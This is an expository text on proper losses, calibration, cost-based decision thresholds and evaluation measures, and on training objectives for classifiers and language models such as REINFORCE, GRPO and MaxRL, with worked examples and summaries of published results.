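Stopping training when the validation log-loss is lowest may be a mistake if a later correction can remove most of the calibration error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their lowest values at different times, and the total loss was lowest in between.

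They recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest validation log-loss after this correction. In their CIFAR-10 example, this selects a later epoch, when the uncorrected log-loss has already started to rise. During the extra epochs, the network keeps learning to separate the labels but also becomes more overconfident, which the final temperature corrects.

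A linear model shows why calibration error and refinement error can be reduced separately. Suppose each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, and both classes are equally common. The direction of the weight vector determines the error rate and the refinement error, and its length determines the model's confidence. Berta and colleagues prove that whenever the direction is better than chance, some length makes the calibration error exactly zero. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so training can focus on the direction.

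In experiments with two networks on three image datasets, the new stopping rule usually gave a lower test log-loss than ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were noisier. Stopping at the lowest validation error rate, as Soudry and colleagues advise, often gave a poor log-loss on tabular data even after temperature scaling. The error rate doesn't change when the ordering of cases on the same side of the decision boundary improves.

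The stopping rule matters most when a model passes over the same data many times. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass are often close to calibrated, and that fine-tuning them over several passes can undo this. (Reinforcement learning raises separate problems for language models, which a later section covers.)

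## Should a model be trained for one decision or for probabilities?

A hospital that uses a model only to decide whom to treat needs a yes or no for each patient. It can train a classifier to make that decision directly, or it can estimate each patient's probability of disease and then weigh the harm of treating a healthy patient against the harm of missing a sick one. Estimating probabilities first does better when the model class contains the true probabilities, and the hospital can then change how it weighs the harms without retraining. Training for the decision can do better when the model class is too simple for the data, provided the hospital knows in advance how to weigh the harms.

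### Vapnik's advice

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the creators of the support vector machine, advised against solving a problem by first solving a harder, more general one. Cherkassky (2007) traces this advice to Vapnik's work of 1995 and calls it the "Keep-It-Direct Principle". Estimating probabilities is harder than classifying in this sense, because someone who knows η(x), the true probability of a positive label, can derive the best decision however the two kinds of error are weighted, but can't derive η(x) from a perfect classifier.

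*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) treats classification and density estimation as separate problems. It uses the 0-1 loss for classification and the negative logarithm of the estimated density for density estimation, which leads to maximum likelihood.

Vapnik, in *Universal Learning Technology* (2005), argues that the conditional probability is difficult to estimate when there are many features, because the estimate needs many parameters and, since the problem is ill-posed, a lot of data for each one. He considers the classical methods unjustified when there are fewer than about ten examples per parameter. The alternative is to look for any rule in a chosen set that makes few mistakes, without trying to recover the process that produced the labels.

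Vapnik cites a contest to predict the biological activity of molecules as evidence that easier problems have better solutions. The training set had 1,909 examples, each with 139,351 yes-or-no features. The winning entry classified 68.1% of the 634 test molecules correctly. A support vector machine reached 74.5%, and a version that predicted labels only for those 634 molecules, without learning a rule for all molecules, reached 82.3%. Both support vector machines predicted labels, so the difference between them isn't evidence that estimating probabilities does any harm.

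Part of the objection also does not apply to logistic regression, which estimates η(x) without modelling the distribution of the inputs. With D features it has D + 1 parameters, the same number as a halfspace. The support vector machine is indirect too, because it minimises the hinge loss instead of the number of errors.

### From probabilities to decisions

The other approach estimates probabilities first and brings in the costs at the end. Suppose a false alarm costs a and a missed case costs b. Dividing both costs by a + b makes them add up to 1, as in the earlier example of the doctor, so treating a patient whose probability of disease is η is better when

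η > t, where t = a/(a + b).

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold t is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. For a patient with a probability of 0.2, the expected harm is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with treatment and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 without it, so the hospital should treat. A classifier that minimises the error rate labels the same patient healthy, because 0.2 is below its threshold of one half, which is right only when the two mistakes are equally harmful.

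The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but treating a sick patient also has a cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost model that Angstrom proposed in 1922 for weather warnings. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and failing to act costs L if it happens. The threshold is then C/L. With C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is again 0.1, and a missed case costs 9 more than treating it would have.

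Probabilities also help when there are more than two options. Suppose a follow-up test settles the diagnosis at half the cost of a false alarm. The option with the lowest expected cost is then no treatment below a probability of 0.056, the test between 0.056 and 0.5, and immediate treatment above 0.5. A classifier trained for the threshold of 0.1 gives the same answer for patients with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, although the first should be tested and the second treated immediately.

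### Surrogates with built-in costs

Minimising the cost of mistakes directly is at least as hard as minimising the error rate, which is the special case of equal costs. Someone who wants to train for the decision therefore needs a surrogate here too. The simplest takes an ordinary margin loss φ and gives the two labels different weights:

(1 − t)·φ(s) for positive cases, t·φ(−s) for negative cases,

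where s is the score. With t = 0.1, positive cases have nine times the weight of negative ones.

Scott's *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) proves that the weighted loss is consistent for these costs exactly when φ is consistent for the error rate. The hinge loss also keeps its linear bound, so if a missed case costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t, the excess cost is at most the excess weighted hinge risk.

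Scott's theory also covers surrogates that use different curves for the two labels. Let ℓ₊ be the loss on positive cases and ℓ₋ the loss on negative cases, both convex and with a slope at zero. The best score has to change sign at η = t, so the expected loss must be flat at a score of zero when η = t. This gives the condition

t·ℓ₊′(0) + (1 − t)·ℓ₋′(0) = 0,

together with a negative slope for ℓ₊ and a positive one for ℓ₋ at zero.

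The condition can be used to find mistakes in methods for unbalanced data, where one label is rare. Some of these methods multiply the score by a factor γ on negative cases, so the loss there becomes φ(−γs). This also multiplies the slope at zero by γ, and Scott shows that the loss must be divided by γ to compensate. With t = 0.1 and γ = 2, leaving out the division raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.18, so a patient with a probability of 0.15 wrongly goes untreated. For the non-convex sigmoid loss, the threshold is wrong even with the division. With equal costs and γ = 2, it is 0.376 instead of 0.5.

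Another common practice is to give the rare label extra weight until both labels have the same total weight. If 1% of patients have the disease, each of them gets 99 times the weight of a healthy patient, which implies a probability threshold of 0.01. That is right only if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Scott repeats a warning by Steinwart that the weights that seem to work well on unbalanced data need not match how bad each error actually is.

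For log-loss, the effect of the weights is easy to calculate. The best score becomes

s = log(η/(1 − η)) + log((1 − t)/t),

which is the usual log-odds plus a constant, 2.20 for t = 0.1. At η = 0.2 the score is −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81, so the decision is to treat. A model that can represent any function therefore makes the same decisions whether its developer weights the log-loss or moves the threshold afterwards. In a restricted model, the weights change which cases the model fits well.

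The weighted hinge loss, like the ordinary one, yields a label but no probability, so the developer has to retrain the model whenever the misclassification costs change.

| Change | Model of probabilities | Hinge classifier trained for t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A missed case now costs four times a false alarm | move the threshold to 0.2 | retrain with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Patients weigh the two mistakes differently | use a different threshold for each patient | train one classifier per cost ratio |
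| A follow-up test becomes available | compare three expected costs | train for a new problem with three options |

### Does estimating probabilities need more data?

For some time, theory suggested that this flexibility came with a need for much more data to reach good decisions. A plug-in classifier estimates η(x) and predicts +1 when the estimate is at least one half. Its excess error is at most twice the average distance between the estimate and η(x). If η has D inputs and smoothness r (roughly the number of derivatives it has), this bound shrinks like n^(−r/(2r + D)) with n examples, which is always slower than 1/√n. Methods that minimise the number of training errors were known to reach 1/√n or better.

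Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, point out that this comparison isn't quite legitimate. The slow rate assumes that η is smooth and the fast one assumes that the decision boundary is simple, and neither assumption implies the other. They also prove a much better rate for plug-in classifiers under the noise condition introduced earlier, where a larger β means fewer inputs with η close to one half. The excess error is then at most of order

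n^(−r(1 + β)/(2r + D)).

The proof uses the fact that an estimate gives the wrong label only if its error is at least |η(x) − 1/2|. Where η(x) is 0.9, the estimate has to be wrong by at least 0.4, and for a suitable estimator the chance of such a large error falls exponentially as data accumulate. Smaller errors matter only for inputs where η(x) is near 1/2, which the noise condition makes rare. The same reasoning applies to any other threshold.

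The table shows each rate for n = 10,000 examples, with β = 1 and r = 2, ignoring constant factors. For comparison, 1/√n is 0.01.

| Features | Older bound for plug-in classifiers | Audibert and Tsybakov's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

With ten features the rate is still slow, as Vapnik feared. But Audibert and Tsybakov prove that under the same assumptions no classifier can have a better worst-case rate in either row, even one that doesn't estimate probabilities. The rate is slow because η is assumed only to be smooth. They conclude that the choice of assumption matters more than the choice between the two kinds of procedure.

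Their theorem requires the inputs to be spread fairly evenly, with no regions where data are very sparse, and its estimator fits local polynomials instead of minimising log-loss. Without the condition on the inputs, the best possible rate for two features in this example slows to 1/√n. A hybrid method reaches that rate by considering many candidate functions for η, thresholding each at one half, and keeping the one with the fewest training errors.

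When η stays at least a fixed distance from one half, the excess error of a plug-in classifier can fall exponentially with n. If the only assumptions are this gap and a simple decision boundary, no method can guarantee a rate faster than about (log n)/n.

### When the model class is wrong

Audibert and Tsybakov's estimators can approximate any smooth η. Many practical models have a fixed number of parameters, and their class may not contain the truth at all. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways of making decisions from data:

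- Estimate-then-optimise fits the model by maximum likelihood, which minimises log-loss, and then makes the best decision for the fitted model.
- Integrated estimation and optimisation chooses the parameters whose resulting decisions would have cost least on the data.
- Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision that would have cost least on the data.

If the model class contains the true distribution and there is enough data, estimating first is best and using no model is worst. If the class does not contain it, the order is reversed. In the first case, the losses of all three methods approach the lowest possible loss at the same rate, 1/n, but maximum likelihood has the smallest random error in its parameters. The advantage is not only on average, since estimating first is no more likely than the other methods to exceed any given amount of excess loss.

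Both cases arise for a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing demand. If each unsold copy costs 1 and each missed sale costs 9, the best order is the 90th percentile of demand, by the same reasoning that gave the threshold of 0.1.

Suppose first that demand is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1,000, and that the seller correctly assumes an exponential distribution. The best order is 2.303 times the mean, so the seller can average past demand and multiply by 2.303. Ordering the 90th percentile of past demand also works, but with many observations that estimate has 1.7 times the variance and leads to 1.7 times the average excess cost.

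Now suppose that demand is spread evenly between 0 and 2,000. The mean is still 1,000, so the seller who assumes an exponential distribution still orders about 2,303 copies, more than anyone could sell, at an average cost of 1,303. As data accumulates, the 90th percentile of past demand approaches 1,800, and ordering that many copies costs 900 on average. More data would not help the first seller, because the error comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

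Elmachtoub and colleagues' theorems cover decisions that can vary smoothly, such as the size of an order. Deciding whether to treat a patient is a simpler type of problem, in which the cost is linear in the decision. For that type, they cite Hu and colleagues, who found that estimating first can converge much faster than the integrated method when the model class contains the truth.

The miscalibrated logistic regression from the previous section shows how miscalibration can worsen a treatment decision. In that example, the true probability was 0 for x below −1 and at least one half above −1, and the fitted forecast was σ(1.45x). With a treatment threshold of 0.1, the best rule treats everyone with x above −1, for an average loss of 0.25 per patient if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. The fitted forecast reaches 0.1 at x = −1.52, so a hospital using it also treats patients between −1.52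 and −1, all of whom are healthy. This raises the average loss to 0.31.

Moving the threshold on the forecast from 0.1 to 0.19 removes the extra cost without retraining. Flores and colleagues cite a proof by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. A developer can therefore train on log-loss and choose the threshold that has the lowest cost on held-out data. This works only if the scores rank the patients roughly correctly. No threshold can correct a linear model whose boundary points in the wrong direction, as in the earlier examples with outliers.

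### One predictor for many losses

On a particular decision, a restricted model trained on log-loss may do worse than a rival trained for that decision. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a single predictor that avoids this for many losses at once. An omnipredictor is defined relative to a set of losses and a class of rival models. For every loss in the set, a simple adjustment of its forecasts has an expected loss at most slightly higher than that of the best rival for that loss. The adjustment depends on the loss but needs no retraining, and for a treatment decision it is the threshold rule.

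*Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) explains that the original theorem covers convex losses with limited slope and requires the predictor to be multicalibrated. This means that its forecasts must match the actual frequencies within each of many overlapping groups. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that also covers non-convex losses under a weaker condition, ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that the average forecast must be right in each group.

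For treatment decisions, the later version has a short proof. The groups are the sets of patients that each rival rule would treat. The proof compares the decisions' losses under the real outcomes with their losses under outcomes drawn at random from the model's own forecasts.

1. Thresholding the forecasts at t costs the same on real and imagined outcomes, because the forecasts are calibrated.
2. On imagined outcomes, thresholding at t is the best possible rule, because the forecasts are then the true probabilities.
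3. Each rival rule costs the same on real and imagined outcomes, because its cost depends only on how many of the patients it treats, and how many of the others, are ill.

So thresholding the forecasts at t gives a loss no higher than any rival rule's, for every t. For example, one rival might treat everyone over 60. If the forecasts for people over 60 average 0.3 and 30% of them are ill, and the average forecast for everyone else also matches their rate of illness, then the loss calculated for that rule from the forecasts is correct, however missed cases and unnecessary treatments are weighted.

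If logistic regression minimizes log-loss without a penalty on the weights, its average forecast equals the observed frequency of the outcome in every group marked by one of its yes-or-no features. The model may still be miscalibrated, and its averages may be wrong in groups that no single feature marks.

The hard part of training an omnipredictor is finding and correcting every group where its forecasts are wrong. Doing this with all halfspaces as the comparison class would give a predictor whose error rate is at most slightly above OPT, the lowest error rate of any halfspace. The earlier hardness results indicate that no efficient method can do this for arbitrary inputs. A smaller comparison class makes the task easier but weakens the guarantee, which covers only comparisons with classifiers in that class.

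### Is accuracy the right measure?

The same disagreement affects how people evaluate models. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, on machine learning, fairness and health. Accuracy was the most common measure at the machine learning and fairness conferences, where more than half of the papers on two-label classifiers used it. Proper losses such as log-loss and the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

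Accuracy implies a probability threshold of one half. Flores and colleagues object that in criminal sentencing this threshold treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Accuracy can also reward a useless model when a disease is rare. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, notes that a model which calls every patient healthy has high accuracy in that case.

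Replacing the threshold of one half with another fixed threshold isn't always enough, because people may disagree about the right one. In prostate cancer screening, patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the loss from mistakes over a range of thresholds. The Brier score and log-loss already average over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with different weights.

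Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected to such averages in 2017 because they include thresholds that no doctor would use. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* compares two tests for a disease that 20% of patients have and that is easy to treat but fatal if missed. One test detects 50% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy, and the other detects 95% of the sick and clears 50% of the healthy. The table gives the results per 1,000 patients when a missed case is considered nine times as bad as a false alarm.

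| Strategy | Missed cases | False alarms | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that rarely gives false alarms | 100 | 40 | 14% | 940 |
| Test that rarely misses cases | 10 | 400 | 41% | 490 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 800 | 80% | 800 |
| Treat no one | 200 | 0 | 20% | 1,800 |

The test with the lower error rate has almost twice the expected loss of the other, and even treating everyone has a lower expected loss. For yes-or-no tests, the Brier score equals the error rate if positive results count as forecasts of 1 and negative results as forecasts of 0, so it also favours the wrong test. If each result instead counts as a calibrated probability, the wrong test still has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139 (lower is better).

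Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit, which applies a single threshold t:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t),

where both shares are fractions of all patients. At t = 0.1, net benefit is 0.146 for the test that rarely misses cases and 0.096 for the other. The two are equal at t = 0.2, where a missed case costs four times a false alarm. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, make the same objection to the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and recall (the share of sick patients detected). For the two tests above, F1 is 0.59 and 0.48, so it also favours the one that misses half the cases.

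Flores and colleagues accept that net benefit is right when the threshold is fixed. For thresholds that are uncertain but limited to a range from a to b, they propose a bounded Brier score. It moves every forecast outside the range to the nearer end, and does the same with the labels, coded as 0 and 1. The average cost over the range is then

(Brier score of the adjusted forecasts − Brier score of the adjusted labels)/(2(b − a)).

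The paper leaves out the factor of two, which doesn't affect comparisons between models. If the range of thresholds ends at 0.03, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 get the same score, because both lead to treatment at every threshold in the range. When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons of Assel and colleagues, the bounded score ranked the tests in much the same order as net benefit did at a threshold of 5%.

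They also tried a bounded version of log-loss on breast cancer prevention. Doctors often recommend the drug tamoxifen when a woman's risk exceeds a threshold, but guidelines put that threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. The comparison includes two versions of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. One was modified during training to use a threshold of 2%.

| Model | Log-loss over all thresholds | Log-loss over 1.66% to 3% |
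|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost modified for 2% | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The modified model performs best of the four in the range that matters for tamoxifen, though it performs worst overall. It remains the best for moderately wider or narrower ranges, but it would be a bad choice for anyone who needed the risk estimates for another purpose.

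When resources are fixed, capacity determines the threshold rather than costs. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds gives them to the ten patients with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. Flores and colleagues consider it suitable when the number of places varies, but advise against it when cases don't compete for places. In that setting, AUC weights thresholds according to the model's own scores, so it may imply different costs for different models.

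### How good is the model, and how settled are the costs?

The model class has to be accurate near the thresholds people will use. Its errors elsewhere do little harm because, at a threshold of 0.1, a forecast of 0.6 leads to the same treatment as a forecast of 0.9. Developers rarely know in advance whether a class is accurate enough, but they can test it by training one model on ordinary log-loss and another on a loss that weights mistakes by the harm they do. They can then compare how much harm each model's mistakes do on held-out data at every plausible threshold.

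If the two models have about the same weighted error at the intended threshold, predicting probabilities does not make the decisions worse, and the probabilities remain useful if the error weights change. If the decision-specific model has clearly lower weighted error there but higher weighted error elsewhere, like the modified breast cancer model, the model class cannot fit all thresholds well at once. The decision-specific model is then the better choice for a hospital whose error weights are settled. A hospital that expects new guidelines, or whose patients disagree about the side effects, has more reason to keep the probabilities and look for a more flexible model.

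## Which objective trains neural networks to higher accuracy?

The best objective depends on the neural network and its training labels. Objectives close to log-loss do better when the network starts with a low chance of being right and the labels are reliable. Objectives close to the 0-1 loss can do better when developers fine-tune a model that already performs well on most of the task, because the targets to which it assigns low probability are often noise.

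### Squared loss and cross-entropy

Developers of ordinary classifiers long chose between different surrogates for 0-1 loss. Most used cross-entropy and believed that it gave higher accuracy than squared loss. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, tested this belief on several major network designs for language, speech and images. They kept the published training settings and changed the loss. Squared loss gave better results in most of the language and speech experiments, while cross-entropy was slightly ahead on images. Squared loss was also less sensitive to the random starting weights.

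The theory gives no reason to expect a large gap in accuracy between log-loss and squared loss. Both are consistent, and for both the excess error is bounded in terms of the square root of the excess surrogate risk. Hui and Belkin argued that squared loss should become part of standard practice on an equal footing with log-loss, but this did not happen for language models. Five years later, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) still described log-loss as the default for fine-tuning them.

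### Training on the target itself

If a model samples its answer from its predicted probabilities, its expected error rate is the sampled 0-1 loss, 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. This loss is smooth, so gradient descent can minimise it directly. Software can compute p and its gradient directly for a small classifier. But a language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and computing p would then require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end in the right answer, which is infeasible.

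Sampling solves this problem. Let m(z) be the probability that the model writes the text z, and let r(z) be 1 if the answer in z is right and 0 otherwise. Then p is the sum of m(z)·r(z) over all texts. Because the gradient of m(z) equals m(z) times the gradient of log m(z),

∇p = average of r(z)·∇log m(z) over texts drawn from the model.

Training can estimate this average by sampling N answers, marking them, and raising the log-probability of the right ones. This method, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Any program can do the marking, because the method doesn't need the derivative of the mark, r. REINFORCE removes the flatness of the 0-1 loss, but local minima can remain.

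The basic estimate is noisy, so most versions subtract a baseline from each mark. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average mark of the other answers to the same problem. This also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and the estimate still follows the gradient of p on average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method from 2024, subtracts the average mark of the whole group of answers and divides by the standard deviation of their marks. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, leaving aside some technical safeguards, this division means GRPO in effect maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p.

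### How much weight does a hard problem get?

All these objectives have a gradient of the form w(p)·∇p, so they differ only in w(p), the weight on a problem with pass rate p. The table includes MaxRL, which approximates log-loss by sampling.

| Objective | Weight w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (REINFORCE, RLOO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
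| MaxRL, truncated at 16 | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶)/p | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Log-loss | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO gives a nearly solved problem as much weight as a nearly hopeless one.

A small p also makes ∇p small, which slows expected-reward training further. If p = σ(s) for a single score s, the slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), while the slope of log p is 1 − p. At p = 0.001, the slope of p is about 0.001 and the slope of log p is about 1. If the score follows the gradient continuously at the same learning rate, going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 takes about 1,013 units of time with expected reward, 63 with GRPO and 8 with log-loss. A higher learning rate would speed up training on this example, but it would also enlarge the steps on examples already near p = 0.5.

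### Maximum likelihood from right-or-wrong marks

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* rewrites the power series for log-loss in terms of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is right, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In terms of gradients, the series becomes

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½·∇pass@2 + ⅓·∇pass@3 + …

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹·∇p. Dividing it by k and summing over all k gives ∇p a weight of 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. Expected-reward training keeps only the first term of this series, while stopping after T terms gives the weight (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p.

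The estimator is simple. REINFORCE adds up ∇log m(z) over the right answers and divides by the number of answers, N. MaxRL divides the same sum by the number of right answers, K, and makes no update when K is zero. If at least one answer is right, the average over right answers has the expected value ∇log p. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected update is

(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)·∇p/p,

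which is exactly the series cut off after N terms. For REINFORCE, drawing more answers reduces the noise around a fixed objective. For MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to log-loss.

The practical version of MaxRL subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides the result by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Because MaxRL skips groups with no right answer, it follows the first N − 1 terms of the series. If one of 16 answers is right, that answer gets a weight of 1 in RLOO, 3.9 in GRPO and 15 in MaxRL. If eight are right, each right answer gets 0.53 in RLOO and 1 in both GRPO and MaxRL.

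### Where reward training stalls

Image classification allows a direct comparison of the two objectives because a network can be trained on either one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a ResNet-50 network from random weights to classify ImageNet photographs. In the reward-trained versions, the network sampled labels from its own predicted probabilities and received a reward of 1 for the correct label. With 1,000 categories, the untrained network was right about 0.1% of the time.

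REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with a very large number of labels drawn per image. After 1,500 steps, its pass rates on a sample of test images were still below 0.3%. GRPO learned but remained worse than log-loss. MaxRL came close to log-loss, both in the probability of the right label and in ordinary accuracy, once it drew at least 1,024 labels per image. The researchers tried eight learning rates from 0.001 to 1, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain these results.

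The one-score calculation predicts this stall, which depends on the low starting point, as the paper acknowledges. A pretrained model produces usable REINFORCE gradients, although they are still weak on hard problems.

### Mazes and mathematics

The next two tests used tasks where nobody can compute log-loss directly. In one, a network with 3 million parameters trained on a million different mazes to learn to find its way through them. In the other, a language model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 passes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the final percentages on test problems. The PKPO method maximises pass@k for one chosen k, here 16.

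| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL even beat PKPO at pass@16, by 92.2% to 76.7% on mazes and by 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K. In a second maze experiment, RLOO with 128 answers per maze did worse than MaxRL with four.

Expected-reward training maximises pass@1, so a model that fully maximised it on the training problems could not score below MaxRL on them. MaxRL's lead at pass@1 must therefore come from how training proceeds, or from how well the result carries over to new problems. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes through the training data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. By then GRPO and RLOO had pushed most training problems to a pass rate near 0 or 1, and a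 problem that the model never solves provides no right answers to learn from.

Expected reward can be the better objective for a single attempt when a model can only improve on some problems by getting worse on others. Suppose it can reach pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two problems, or 0.45 on both. The first option has the higher expected reward, averaging 0.5 against 0.45, but the second has the lower log-loss. With eight attempts per problem, the first option solves 78% on average and the second 99%, so minimizing log-loss gives the better result here for someone who can check several answers and keep a correct one.

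The largest models tested, Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO at pass@1, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many answers to reach the same pass@k. MaxRL's pass@k was also higher than the base model's in seven of eight cases, whereas GRPO's fell below it at large k. When the final answer was the most common of many, a method that needs no checker, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14% on BeyondAIME with MaxRL and 7% with GRPO. The scores on MATH-500 were closer, at 74.0% and 72.4%.

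The paper also suggests that MaxRL can teach abilities the base model lacks. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition at least once, while GRPO and the base model each solved 23. But on the three problems that only MaxRL solved, it was right in 15 of 12,288 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about as often.

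### Limits and follow-ups

MaxRL assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. It also requires new answers from the current model at every step, and a problem provides no training signal when all its answers are wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 answers.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) removed the first restriction in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Setting a threshold turns a mark between 0 and 1, such as one for a program's speed, into a right-or-wrong test. Their method maximises the average log-probability of exceeding a randomly drawn threshold, and reduces to MaxRL when only two marks are possible. Models trained with it learned to solve mazes from an initial success rate of 0.01%, where expected-reward methods failed. On a code-speedup task, the best of 1,024 programs was 7.7 times as fast as the original,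 while models trained with GRPO and RLOO had learned to copy their input.

Training may not strictly require fresh answers. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by maximum likelihood on saved answers from MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO runs, kept in their original order. This reproduced the performance of the original runs and exceeded their pass@k at large k on two benchmarks, though the original runs were still needed to produce the answers.

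Other work disputes that log-loss is the ideal objective to approximate. In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the classical case for maximum likelihood assumes the data come from a fixed population. In reward training, the model generates its own data, which change with every update, so the classical guarantees don't carry over. Their method weights each problem by the rank of its pass rate among all problems, and they report better results than GRPO and other methods on several benchmarks.

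Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies weights p^(−γ), where p is a problem's pass rate, γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives log-loss. Raising γ puts more emphasis on rare successes but also increases noise. With 32 answers and γ = 1, the average direction of the right answers gets the same weight however many there are. With γ = 2, it gets 16.5 times as much weight when one answer is right as when all 32 are, although a direction estimated from a single answer is the least reliable. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation measure, how easily each problem's pass rate can be changed, and the noise. The argument is mathematical and uses stylised examples rather than trained models.

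Larger experiments also favour a moderate emphasis on hard problems. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared weightings on programming, mathematics and software engineering, using models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. It measures a problem's influence on training by w(p)·p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem and w(p) is the weight. For expected reward, this influence is highest at p = 0.5. Pass@100 was best when the peak lay between 0.25 and 0.4, so the hardest problems should not dominate training.

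This conflicts less with the practical version of MaxRL than with exact log-loss. Exact log-loss has an influence of 1 − p, which is highest for problems the model almost never solves, but truncation lowers the influence of those problems. By the same measure, the influence in practical MaxRL peaks at about p = 0.17 with 16 answers per problem and at about 0.26 with eight, which is inside the range that Decugis and colleagues recommend.

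### When fine-tuning works better with −p

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written solutions one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The usual loss is −log p for each token, where p is the probability of the token in the written solution. Li and colleagues compared it with −p, which differs from the sampled 0-1 loss only by a constant. They used three kinds of task:

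- mathematics, where the models already gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8;
- medical questions, where the average was about 0.5;
- puzzles that ask for words drawn in large letters made of text characters, where it was about 0.01.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning, averaged over five mathematics or ten medical benchmarks.

| Task | Base model | Before fine-tuning | −log p | −p |
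|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Letter puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

On mathematics, −p was clearly better than log-loss. Fine-tuning the Qwen model with log-loss barely improved it overall and made it worse on two of the five benchmarks. On medicine, the two losses were about equal. On the puzzles, −p failed completely because the probabilities started so low that the gradient almost vanished, as happened with REINFORCE on ImageNet.

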